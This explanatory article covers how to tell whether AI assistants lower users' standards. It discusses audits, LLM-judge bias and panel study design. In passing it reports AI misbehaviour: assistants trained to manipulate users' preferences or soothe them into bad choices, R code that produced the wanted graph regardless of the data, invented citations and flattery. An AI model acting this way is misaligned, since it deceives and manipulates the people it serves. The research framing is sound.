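# Measuring whether AI assistants make their users easier to satisfy

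## What it means for users' standards to fall, and why satisfaction alone cannot show it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write text and carry out tasks when asked in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast body of human writing. To find out whether people like the answers, the companies that make these assistants collect thumbs-up clicks, run surveys and look for signs of pleasure or annoyance in the conversations. They also use some of that feedback to train later models.

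Satisfaction can rise because answers have improved or because users have come to accept less. Telling the two apart requires a measure of what users will accept and a measure of answer quality that does not depend on what users like, ideally for the same people over a long period. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study with both measures, so most of the evidence is indirect.

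Satisfaction with ChatGPT, at least, has gone up. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers on a representative sample of conversations to infer users' reactions to answers from their next messages. According to Solveo's summary of the study, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, "good" interactions were about three times as common as "bad" ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The labels don't show why the ratio rose.

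### One user and seven explanations

A graduate student might have an assistant write the code for her statistics. In January she accepts 70% of its answers as they are and asks for changes to the rest. By June she accepts 80%, and her average rating has risen slightly. Why might she be asking for changes less often?

- The answers are better.
- She accepts worse answers than she used to.
- She has learned that the assistant is reliable at this sort of code, so she no longer reads every line. Her trust is justified if the errors she now misses are rare.
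- She has grown freer with high marks. This is scale shift, a change in how a person uses a rating scale with no change in what the person would accept. It can explain her ratings, though not the drop in her requests for changes.
- She asks for easier things. Her task mix, the proportions of different kinds of request that she brings, has changed.
- She finds and fixes the errors somewhere else, so her corrections no longer appear in the chat.
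- She has given up. She no longer expects a second attempt to help, so she closes the window and writes the code herself or drops the task.

Real users do several of these things. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate student workers at an American university, 35 of whom used LLMs. Thirty-one described checking answers outside the LLM, and 22 had stopped using it for some tasks but not others. One student stopped using LLMs to find research papers because they kept inventing them, and checking which were real took as long as an ordinary search. Another, who does statistics in the programming language R, accepted code without noticing that the assistant had added a function that generated the graph the student wanted to see, whatever the data. After discovering this, the student used the assistant only as a last resort,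 mostly for tasks that did not need complete accuracy.

All three students might now complain less in the chat window, though only the third ever accepted a bad answer. Continued use is also poor evidence of satisfaction, since Viana and colleagues found people who kept using a tool they distrusted because their peers and departments expected the productivity it brought. The experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) suggest that people can become quicker to give up after only brief use. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI help, they abandoned tasks more often once they had to work alone.

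Large samples also suggest that a user's silence is weak evidence of a good answer. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked about 63% of them as containing a failure, and in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Some of those users had believed a confident wrong answer, and many others had left the conversation.

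### The standard as a threshold

A user's standard is the lowest answer quality that the user will accept for a given task without asking for better, correcting the answer or going elsewhere. Standard-lowering drift is a fall in that standard over time for the same kind of task, caused by using an assistant. By these definitions, the student who closes the window has not lowered her standard, because she went elsewhere. If she uses the poor code because asking again seems pointless, she has lowered it, even if she is unhappy with the code.

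Experimenters can observe acceptance quite directly. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants accepted a response by choosing a statement that it was already good and that they would use it. Of the 540 responses, 360 broke a constraint of the task. But the experimenters did not count a request for changes as a caught error, because a participant might have asked for changes out of personal taste.

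A simple model makes the problem precise. Let q be the average quality of the answers to some kind of task, s the user's standard, and e a random term that averages zero. The random term covers the ordinary spread between good and bad answers and between careful and hurried readings. The user accepts an answer when

q + e ≥ s.

If e follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, the share of answers the user accepts is Φ((q − s)/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

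With σ set to 1, the student's acceptance rate of 70 per cent in January means that the average answer was 0.52 above her standard, because 70 per cent of the curve lies below 0.52. By June her rate was 80 per cent, which puts the gap at 0.84. A rise in quality, a fall in her standard, or a combination of the two could have widened the gap by 0.32. Acceptance depends only on the difference q − s, so no amount of acceptance data can reveal which of the two changed.

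Suppose auditors grade her January and June answers for audited quality, which is quality judged by a procedure that does not depend on whether the user liked the answer. The auditors might run the code, check facts against sources, ask experts to mark the answers blind, or use an LLM judge, a language model that grades language models' answers (and has biases of its own). If they find that audited quality rose by 0.10, that improvement alone would have lifted acceptance from 70% to about 73%, leaving the remaining 0.22 unexplained.

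A lower standard could explain the 0.22, but so could other changes within the model. If the spread σ shrinks from 1 to 0.62 while q and s stay the same, acceptance also climbs from 70% to 80%. An assistant that produces fewer terrible answers and fewer brilliant ones would have this effect without getting better on average. The student's perception could also change. She responds to her impression of an answer, so if that impression becomes 0.22 more favourable, acceptance rises exactly as it would if her standard fell by 0.22. She may have been too suspicious in January and corrected herself, or she may now overrate the code, but her standard is unchanged in either case.

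Auditors' marks also come on their own scale, so they have to be converted into units of σ before anything is subtracted. The conversion requires data on how often users accept answers of known quality.

The same rough calculation works for the ChatGPT figures. Excluding interactions that the classifier could not label, the share of good interactions rose from 75% (three good to one bad) to 80% (four to one). In the model's units, the gap grew by about 0.17. OpenAI's models improved over those months, which may account for the whole increase. But over the longer period that Chatterji and colleagues studied, non-work messages also grew from 53% to more than 70% of all usage, so people were bringing different requests.

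### What each explanation predicts

Two more measurements help separate the explanations. A reference answer is a fixed question and answer that users rate again at each wave of a study, so any change in the rating comes from the rater. The correction rate given an error is the share of audited errors, rather than of all answers, that users challenge.

The second distinction is between how often a user challenges answers and what share of the errors she catches. Suppose that 30 of the student's 100 answers in January contain an error and she challenges 15 of those 30. In June, only 10 of 100 contain an error and she challenges 5 of them. She caught half the errors both times, so the drop in her challenges from 15% of answers to 5% does not show that she became more complacent. To be certain which errors a user faced, researchers can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the answers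 and see whether the user accepts them.

The table gives the pattern that each explanation would produce if it acted alone. The last row is the opposite of standard-lowering drift.

| Explanation | Ratings of new answers | Audited quality | Correction rate given an error | Ratings of reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | Up | Up | Flat | Flat |
| Lower standard | Up | Flat | Down | Up |
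| Justified trust | Flat or up | Flat, with few errors | Down where errors are rare or cheap | Flat |
| Scale shift towards higher marks | Up | Flat | Flat | Up |
| Easier tasks | Up | Up overall, flat within each kind of task | Flat within each kind of task | Flat |
| Checking done elsewhere | No clear direction | Flat | Down in the chat log, flat in the user's finished work | Flat |
| Giving up | Flat, down or missing | Flat | Down | Flat or down |
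| Higher standard | Flat or down | Flat or up | Up | Down |

Scale shift and a lower standard look identical in both rating columns, and only behaviour separates them. Justified trust is harder to tell from a lower standard, because in both cases the user lets more errors through. The prediction for reference answers rests on the assumption that people read an answer, rather than skim it, when asked to rate it. A user who skims because skimming has been safe should then still notice a bad answer, whereas a user whose standard has dropped will notice the flaws and mind them less. The assumption is plausible, but researchers would need to test it.

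Published trends usually fill in only one or two cells of a row. In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in week 4. That could reflect lower standards, justified trust or more persuasive answers. The rate at which participants questioned the AI also rose, from 12.8% to 17.7% by week 2, then fell to 15.6%. The increase in questioning is hard to reconcile with the idea that people had stopped scrutinizing what they read, but these two measures still leave the other columns blank.

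The last row matters as much as the second. Good answers may raise users' expectations, so that work that impressed them in spring seems ordinary by autumn. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points to economic models in which people experience an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to what they expected, and those expectations change. In the student's case, suppose the auditors had found that quality rose by 0.50. If her standard had stayed fixed, she would have accepted about 85% of the June answers. She accepted 80%, so her standard would have risen by 0.18, even though her satisfaction also rose.

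There are only weak hints of this in practice. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) links heavier previous LLM use to lower acceptance of the system's suggestions (a correlation of −0.80). Correlations that large usually come from small samples, and this one compares different people at one time, so it may only mean that demanding writers use LLMs more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people through three weeks of conversations with an AI that flattered and agreed with them. Those users came to report less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, so if their expectations did rise, it was other people who seemed worse by comparison.

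### Where the worry comes from

The concern that software might make people easier to please took shape in research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products to show. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) considers recommenders trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which here rewards the program for engagement over many steps. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, either because more content suits them or because the people who hold them engage more strongly. Such a recommender can therefore earn more reward by shifting users towards those tastes, although no engineer intended it to.

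The idea was tested on simulated users. Each user's preference and each item of content was a direction on a circle, and engagement was higher the closer the two directions were. At every step, a user picked an item from a short list. The user's preference then moved a little, balancing their current taste against whatever taste they expected the recommender to serve well. In some regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, which made them more valuable to a recommender.

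The RL recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a "myopic" one that aimed only at users' current desires. Carroll and colleagues then rescored the same choices by the preferences users had held at the start, and the RL recommender got −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. They also scored the choices by the preferences users would have developed under a recommender that showed items at random, a change they call the natural shift. By those preferences, the scores were −1.09 and 2.01. A company that looked only at engagement would have chosen the recommender that did worse on both other measures. When they trained an RL recommender to score well on all three measures, its engagement fell to 5.28, but it scored 6.21 by initial preferences and 4.57 by natural ones.

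Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to assistants in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their first example, Alice asks her assistant to keep her eating healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If training has rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health may bring more reward than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and truly content. In a second, numerical example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points when it first shows him one. Seeing it makes him like them, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. If each step is scored by Bob's reaction at the time, converting him is the best policy over any run longer than two steps.

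The simulation shows that the incentive can exist and that engagement figures can hide its effects, but it does not estimate how often or how strongly real people change when they use today's assistants. Carroll and colleagues wrote the rule for how their simulated users' tastes changed, and they say they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Those users also changed in what kind of content they liked, whereas a standard concerns how good an answer has to be. A person might keep a taste for careful prose while tolerating more and more factual errors, or the reverse.

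Training also differs, because most of the preference data used to train assistants record short-term reactions, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?*. This weakens the incentive to shape a user over months, but users could change even without that incentive. The myopic recommender in the simulation still drew users' tastes towards one region, and someone might get used to mediocre answers from an assistant whose training doesn't reward lowering their standards.

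### What would have happened anyway

The random recommender provided a counterfactual comparison, one between what happened to users and what would have happened to them without the thing under study. Researchers can run both versions in a simulation, but with real people they can observe only what happened, so they have to find or create a group that stands in for what would have happened.

A panel, a study that measures the same people repeatedly, can show that the student became more accepting, but not that the assistant caused the change. Between January and June she also got better at R, her deadline drew closer, and the company may have replaced the model. Each of these is a confound, something that changes along with assistant use and could itself affect what she accepts. Sorting users by tenure, the time since they first signed up for or used an assistant, introduces several confounds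 at once, because long-standing users joined earlier, have had more practice and chose to stay. Users who did not stay are missing because of attrition, the loss of users from a service or study, which distorts results when those who leave differ from those who remain.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Each participant was randomly assigned a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that drew on a survey about them, or one that had no information about them. Among the 992 who finished, ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points per session in all three groups, including the group whose chatbot kept no memory and so could not get to know the user. Ratings of how appropriate its responses were did not change.

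So ratings can rise without any sign that the assistant has improved, but such a rise does not show that users' standards fell. People may have learned to ask better questions, warmed to the chatbot or found the later topics easier to discuss. A general loosening of standards would presumably have raised the appropriateness ratings too. Every group used a chatbot during the week, so comparing the groups isolates the effect of personalization but does not measure the effect of using a chatbot.

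Non-users are getting hard to find. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 92.7% of survey respondents had used an LLM at least once, and that 55.5% of those who used one weekly or more had started over a year earlier. The few who have never used one are probably unusual in other ways. Many users have already gone through any change that the first months of use cause, and no researcher recorded their standards beforehand.

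### When accepting less does harm

A lower standard can be sensible. If the student wants a quick plot to see whether her data look odd, a rough one will do, and another round of corrections isn't worth the time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative interview study of 192 users, found that people often verified answers that mattered to their work or their lives and generally accepted answers to everyday questions unchecked. They had also adjusted their expectations with experience. Someone who at first expected recipe suggestions to be perfect and later accepts imperfect ones has lost nothing.

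Sharma and colleagues think that a person who has a GPS receiver but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing any power over their own life. They likewise consider deference harmless unless it leads people to false beliefs, to judgements that are not really theirs or to actions at odds with their values.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and suggests consulting two further kinds of preference to judge where harm begins. The first is what a person wants to want. The student, for example, may wish to remain someone who notices bad code. The second is how she wants her preferences to form. She may be content to relax her standards after a year of reliable answers, but object if they fell because the assistant's confident tone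 wore her down, even if she ended up accepting the same code.

One of the yardsticks in the recommender simulation let the earlier self judge, but the 2024 paper on changing reward functions shows why this fails as a general rule. A therapy chatbot that served only the preferences its user held on the first day would keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. An earlier standard can also be mistaken, as when a novice rejects correct code because it looks unfamiliar.

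A user's later approval doesn't settle whether their standards have fallen either. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying the words were not their own.

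For answers that can be right or wrong, a workable way to judge a fall in standards is by what the user knows. The fall is reasonable if she has a fair idea of how good the answers are, would still accept them after seeing their errors, and is not leaving someone else to suffer the consequences. It is harmful if she accepts the code only because she has stopped seeing what is wrong with it, or if the mistake harms the readers of her published results. Her own ratings cannot distinguish a reasonable fall from a harmful one, because the errors that matter most are the ones she missed.

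## Measuring answer quality without relying on what pleases users

Studies of users' standards need an audit that can catch the errors users miss. Without a list of the errors, nobody can calculate from chat logs how often users correct them. And if users come to rate a reference answer more highly, only an independent grade can show whether they have become too lenient or used to be too harsh.

Few auditors have time to read thousands of conversations, so they often use LLM judges to grade them. But a judge may favor the same features that users do. People tend to prefer long, neatly formatted, confident and agreeable answers, and several experiments show that these features sway judges too. This is partly because developers train some judges directly on records of which of two answers people preferred.

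### Testing a judge for bias

To test a judge, researchers take two answers whose relative quality they already know, change something that should not matter, and see whether the verdict changes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark JudgeBiasBench this way in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They started with pairs in which people had marked one answer as better. For features such as length or confidence, a language model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. A second model checked each pair, and the researchers dropped those in which the rewriting seemed to have changed which answer was better. In one illustration, a plain statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 is paired with a false one that begins with "Undoubtedly".

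They tested 18 judges on up to 12 irrelevant features and measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after a feature was changed, which ranged from 10% to 42%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall, but attractive formatting overturned 22% of its correct verdicts, extra length 11%, agreement with the user 8% and confident wording 6%. Extra length overturned 66% of correct verdicts by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model.

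These percentages exaggerate the bias of the better judges, because some verdicts change whenever the text changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times but also from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell only from about 84% to 82%. GPT-3.5-Turbo switched from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs of answers that were equal in quality. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points. In another, one answer was a padded version of the other with no new facts. A fair judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share against it, so 0 means no bias and 1 means that the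 judge chose that answer every time. The table also gives each judge's agreement with human preferences on a separate set of 400 pairs, first with a simple prompt and then with a combination of corrections.

| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards length | Agreement with people, simple prompt | Agreement with people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
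| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

The judges would be right to reward formatting if it made answers easier to read. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The check was very small, but the gap is wide. The judges could also recognize real completeness. When Soumik cut good answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the full version at least 88% of the time.

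Labels can sway an AI judge even when the answers stay the same. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah attached invented dates to pairs of human-written answers. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, but only 42% of the time when the researchers swapped the dates. The swing was 16 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and dates on short stories affected both judges less. The judges had to explain each verdict, and their explanations mentioned only qualities such as clarity and completeness, never the dates.

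Judges look better when they score one answer at a time. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, gave six judges a detailed rubric and asked for marks out of 10. Introducing factual errors cut GPT-5.1's average from 9.20 to 3.38. Padding usually lowered an answer's mark slightly, but the researchers had picked questions whose original answers already scored very highly, which left almost no room for padding to raise the marks. The experiment shows that a judge with a good rubric can punish obvious errors. It provides less evidence about whether polish can raise a mediocre answer's mark, which matters most for drift.

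Judges are also inconsistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. This matters less in an audit of thousands of answers, because random inconsistencies mostly average out and auditors can show the answers in random order. But grading more answers doesn't remove a judge's bias towards polished ones.

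### How well the corrections work

Zhou and colleagues retrained a small judge on examples in which the worse answers had the tempting but irrelevant features. The share of correct verdicts that such a feature could overturn fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without those examples. However, the retrained judge was right more often on the doctored pairs (77%) than on the originals (72%). The doctored pairs usually give the tempting feature to the worse answer, so the judge may partly have learned to mark such features down. If so, it would underrate good answers that are well presented.

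Soumik's best general correction required no retraining. The judge reasoned step by step and scored each answer against a rubric, then repeated this with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differed, the comparison counted as a tie. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points, but its bias towards formatting also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced that bias to 0.49.

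So a judge can agree with people more without being any less swayed by presentation. The agreement figures measure how well a judge predicts which answer people prefer, but a study of falling standards needs a judge that can disagree with people when they are wrong. LLMBar is a better test because it pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. Judging each pair twice, in opposite orders, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

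Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be less biased, but judges differ so much that auditors should test the one they plan to use, on the kinds of answers they plan to grade.

### How a shared bias hides drift

Let q be an answer's real quality and z its polish, which here includes flattery and confidence as well as formatting. If b is how strongly a judge responds to polish, its score is q + bz. Between two dates, the average score changes by

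Δq + bΔz,

where Δ means "change in". A judge that gives every answer the same undeserved bonus does no harm to this comparison, because the bonus cancels out. The danger comes when z changes. Companies have a reason to increase it, since users tend to reward polish.

In the earlier example, the gap between the quality of the student's code and her standard widened by 0.32 between January and June. Suppose the June code is no more correct than the January code, but comes with tidy headings, a confident explanation and a compliment on her research question. If b is 0.4 and z has risen by 0.8, the judge's scores rise by 0.32, exactly enough to explain why she accepts more. Because the judge's scores and the student's ratings rise together, they seem to confirm each other, and the auditors would wrongly conclude that she is accepting better code. In fact, either the presentation has misled her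 or her standard has fallen.

A judge biased against long answers would make the opposite error. If assistants became wordier without becoming less useful, the judge would score their answers lower, and users who were as satisfied as before would appear to have lowered their standards.

Presentation can be part of quality. A clear layout may help the student find the line she needs to change. Auditors can allow for this by grading correctness and clarity separately and deciding how much each counts before they see the results.

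### Checking facts, running tests and waiting for outcomes

Auditors can keep a pleasing style from affecting the grade by asking questions that have a right answer. They write an answer key before questioning the assistant, then mark only whether each answer agrees with the key. For code, they can run the program on tests that the assistant has not seen.

The tests have to target the errors that matter. One of the students Viana and colleagues interviewed had been misled by R code that drew the hoped-for graph regardless of the data. A test that checked only whether a graph appeared would have passed that code. To catch the fault, an auditor would have to run the code on data with a different pattern and see whether the graph changed.

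News organizations have run audits of this kind using claims they know to be false. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes an audit by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Answers to such questions are relatively easy to grade, but good results on well-known falsehoods do not show that an assistant gives sound advice about a tax return or a statistical model.

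Audits that rely on fixed questions also become less reliable over time. Published questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, raising their scores without any wider improvement, so auditors should keep some questions secret. Facts also go out of date, so the answer key needs a date. Auditors should also report how often the assistant declined to answer. An assistant that starts attempting questions it used to refuse may make more errors, even if it answers the questions it already attempted as well as before.

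For a forecast or a medical diagnosis, the truth may become known only later. Auditors can save the answer and compare it with what has happened by a date set in advance. In the student's case, they might ask another researcher to redo her analysis from the raw data and see whether the results match. Whether they match doesn't depend on how pleasant the answer was to read.

But the student may have fixed the assistant's code or added errors of her own, so the final result may not reflect the quality of what the assistant wrote. To grade the assistant alone, the auditors would have to keep its original code and test that too. They would also need a way to account for users who dropped the task and so left no outcome to observe.

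### A large audit by journalists

Many answers can't be checked against a simple key, so an expert has to read them in full. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organized one of the largest audits of this kind, and the EBU published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). This October 2025 edition seems to be the newest, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still quotes its figures.

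Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organizers did not pick them for difficulty. In all, 271 journalists reviewed answers without being told which assistant had produced them. The main results came from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The journalists assessed accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had attributed opinions to the broadcaster that it had not expressed. An inaccuracy counted as significant only if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

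They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. Some errors were very basic. Several answers named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and one of them also gave the date he died.

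Users would struggle to notice many of these problems. A reader has to open a source to find out that it does not support a claim, but Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Reviewers at GPB, the Georgian public broadcaster, complained that ChatGPT and Gemini in particular produced text that read like polished news articles and hid its weaknesses. An audit based on readers' approval might have rewarded that polish.

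The audit has its own weaknesses. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since assistants use their journalism and may take their audiences, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over their content. Each question also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users would not add. Project teams later checked the significant problems that the journalists had flagged, but this would have been more likely to remove false alarms than to find errors the journalists had missed.

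### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

Expert grading is slow. Feng and colleagues recruited graduate-level researchers, who took 7 to 10 minutes to compare each pair of answers. Auditors can save some of this time by having a judge grade a large sample and experts grade a small one, then using the small sample to estimate how far off the judge is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a general version of this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

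Let J(x) be the judge's grade for answer x and Y(x) the experts' grade. The judge grades N answers, and both the judge and the experts grade a further n. The estimate of average quality is

(1/N) Σ J(x) + (1/n) Σ [Y(x) − J(x)],

where the first sum runs over the large sample and the second over the small one. The first term is the judge's average grade and the second is the average correction. If both samples are random draws from the same set of answers, the estimate is unbiased by the experts' standard, no matter how biased the judge is. A poor judge only makes it less precise.

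In the invented example below, a judge and a team of experts decide whether answers are correct. The judge grades 10,000 answers from each month, and both grade another 400.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, 10,000 answers | 78% | 86% |
| Judge's pass rate, 400 answers | 79% | 85% |
| Experts' pass rate, same 400 answers | 72% | 71% |
| Correction | −7 points | −14 points |
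| Corrected estimate | 71% | 72% |

The judge's grades rose by 8 points between January and June, but the corrected rise in quality is 1 point, because the judge was more generous in June. An auditor who kept using the January correction would still have reported a rise of 8 points. The experts therefore have to grade a new sample in every period.

The precision depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. Suppose that in January the judge passed 44 answers that the experts failed and failed 16 that the experts passed, and that in June the numbers were 64 and 8. The 95% margin of error on the change would be about 5.5 points either way. The audit could therefore rule out a rise of 8 points, but not a modest improvement or a modest decline. With the experts' 800 grades alone, the margin would be about 6.3 points, so the judge's 20,000 grades add only a little precision. They would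 add more if the judge agreed with the experts more often. To reach a margin of about 3 points, the experts would have to grade about 1,600 answers a month. At ten minutes each, grading both months' answers would take more than 500 hours.

The correction also carries over any flaws in the experts' grades. If the "experts" are ordinary raters who choose the answer they like, the correction pulls the judge back towards what pleases users. People also grade inconsistently. Feng and colleagues found that about a third of human comparisons on difficult questions did not hold when the answers swapped places. It therefore helps if more than one expert grades each answer, using written criteria and without knowing which assistant or month it came from.

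### Keeping the audit constant

The BBC ran a smaller audit six months before the one with the EBU, and comparing the two shows how hard it can be to measure change over time. In the BBC's own reviews, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. With samples of 362 and then 237 answers, chance alone could plausibly produce a change of about 8 points, so the 14-point fall is probably real. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

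But the audit had changed too. The organizers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. That would have made the second round's results look better. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, which would tend to make the second round's results look worse. The two totals don't show how far these changes cancelled out.

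A repeated audit should therefore use the same questions, rubric and judge. Keeping the judge the same means saving the exact model, its instructions and its settings. A company can alter or withdraw a model it hosts, so auditors are safer with one they can download and store. They should also save the old answers and have the judge grade them again, shuffled in with the new ones. The experiment with invented dates is a good reason to remove dates and model names before grading.

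A frozen judge's training data doesn't cover recent events, so auditors have to supply the facts as they stood on the day of each answer. As assistants improve, the judge may also start to miss their subtler mistakes. Auditors who replace it should have both the old judge and the new one grade answers from every period, so that a change of judge doesn't look like a change in quality. Developers may also train assistants with similar judges, and the assistants would then learn to produce whatever those judges overrate. Freezing the judge doesn't prevent this, but fresh expert samples would reveal it.

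Experts' standards may rise or fall along with everyone else's, since many experts presumably use AI assistants. The auditors can check for this by mixing some unmarked January answers into the June batch. If the experts pass 75% of those January answers in June after passing 72% in January, they have probably become more lenient, which would explain part of any apparent improvement in the June answers.

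Finally, the grader should see the conversation only up to the answer being graded. The user's next message is a reasonable guide to satisfaction, and Chatterji and colleagues used it that way. In an audit of quality, however, a "thanks, that's perfect" could raise the grade of a wrong answer, and a user who left without replying could make a wrong answer look acceptable. Judges respond to reported approval. When Zhou and colleagues added a statement that most people preferred the worse answer, between 9% and 44% of correct verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

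## Users' ratings over time set against audited quality

With an audit in place, researchers could compare its grades with users' ratings of the same answers over many months. Nobody seems to have done this yet for an AI assistant, but how to do it is fairly clear.

### The ideal panel

The researchers would mainly recruit people who have just started using an assistant, or just started using it for a new kind of work, because long-standing users may already have changed. People would join in different months so that a new model doesn't reach all of them at the same stage.

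The early waves should be close together. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarizes older research in which people learned a product, then fitted it into their routines, and finally found it personally meaningful. If standards change mostly while people are learning, a study with waves six months apart would miss the change. The panel might run weekly for the first month and every two months for the rest of the year.

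At each wave, software would pick ten answers at random from each person's real conversations. Soon after reading each answer, the person would rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7 and say whether they would use the answer without changes. Auditors would grade the same answers without seeing the ratings. With 500 people and ten waves, there would be 50,000 answers, so an LLM judge would have to grade most of them and experts would check a sample.

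The researchers would then fit a regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome:

S = αᵢ + βQ + γt + ε.

S is person i's satisfaction with an answer, Q is the answer's audited quality and t is time. Each person has their own intercept, αᵢ, which captures how generously they rate in general. β is the extra satisfaction that comes with one more point of quality, and ε is whatever the formula leaves unexplained.

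The regression gives each person a separate intercept because people differ from the start. In the student survey *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), frequent users trusted ChatGPT more than infrequent users did. Use may have raised their trust, or trusting people may use it more. With separate intercepts, the regression compares each person only with their earlier self.

### What the time coefficient means

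The number of interest is γ, the average change in users' ratings per unit of t when audited quality stays the same. If t counts six-month periods and γ is 0.12, ratings rise by an average of 0.12 points after six months for answers of the same audited quality. A fall in users' standards would produce this rise, but so would several other changes.

People may have started giving high ratings more freely. The question about using the answer unchanged helps check for this, because a change in how people use the rating scale should not by itself change their replies to that question. The assistant may also have adapted to its users in ways the audit doesn't measure, such as remembering that the graduate student likes short comments in her code. She may also bring more of the kinds of tasks she always rated leniently, which researchers can account for by giving each person a separate intercept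 for each kind of task. Or the auditors may have become stricter, so that an answer must now be better to get the same grade.

A negative γ is just as ambiguous. It could mean that users' standards have risen, that users are tired of the survey, or that the auditors have become more lenient.

The regression also cannot fully separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time. Each month of a student's experience is also a month of news coverage, product launches and talk among colleagues. Recruiting people at different times solves only part of the problem, because the personal intercepts absorb the differences in starting date. A steady effect of experience is then indistinguishable from a steady effect of calendar time. The researchers could still detect an uneven effect of experience, such as a jump in everyone's second month of use, regardless of when they joined.

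### How a noisy audit creates drift

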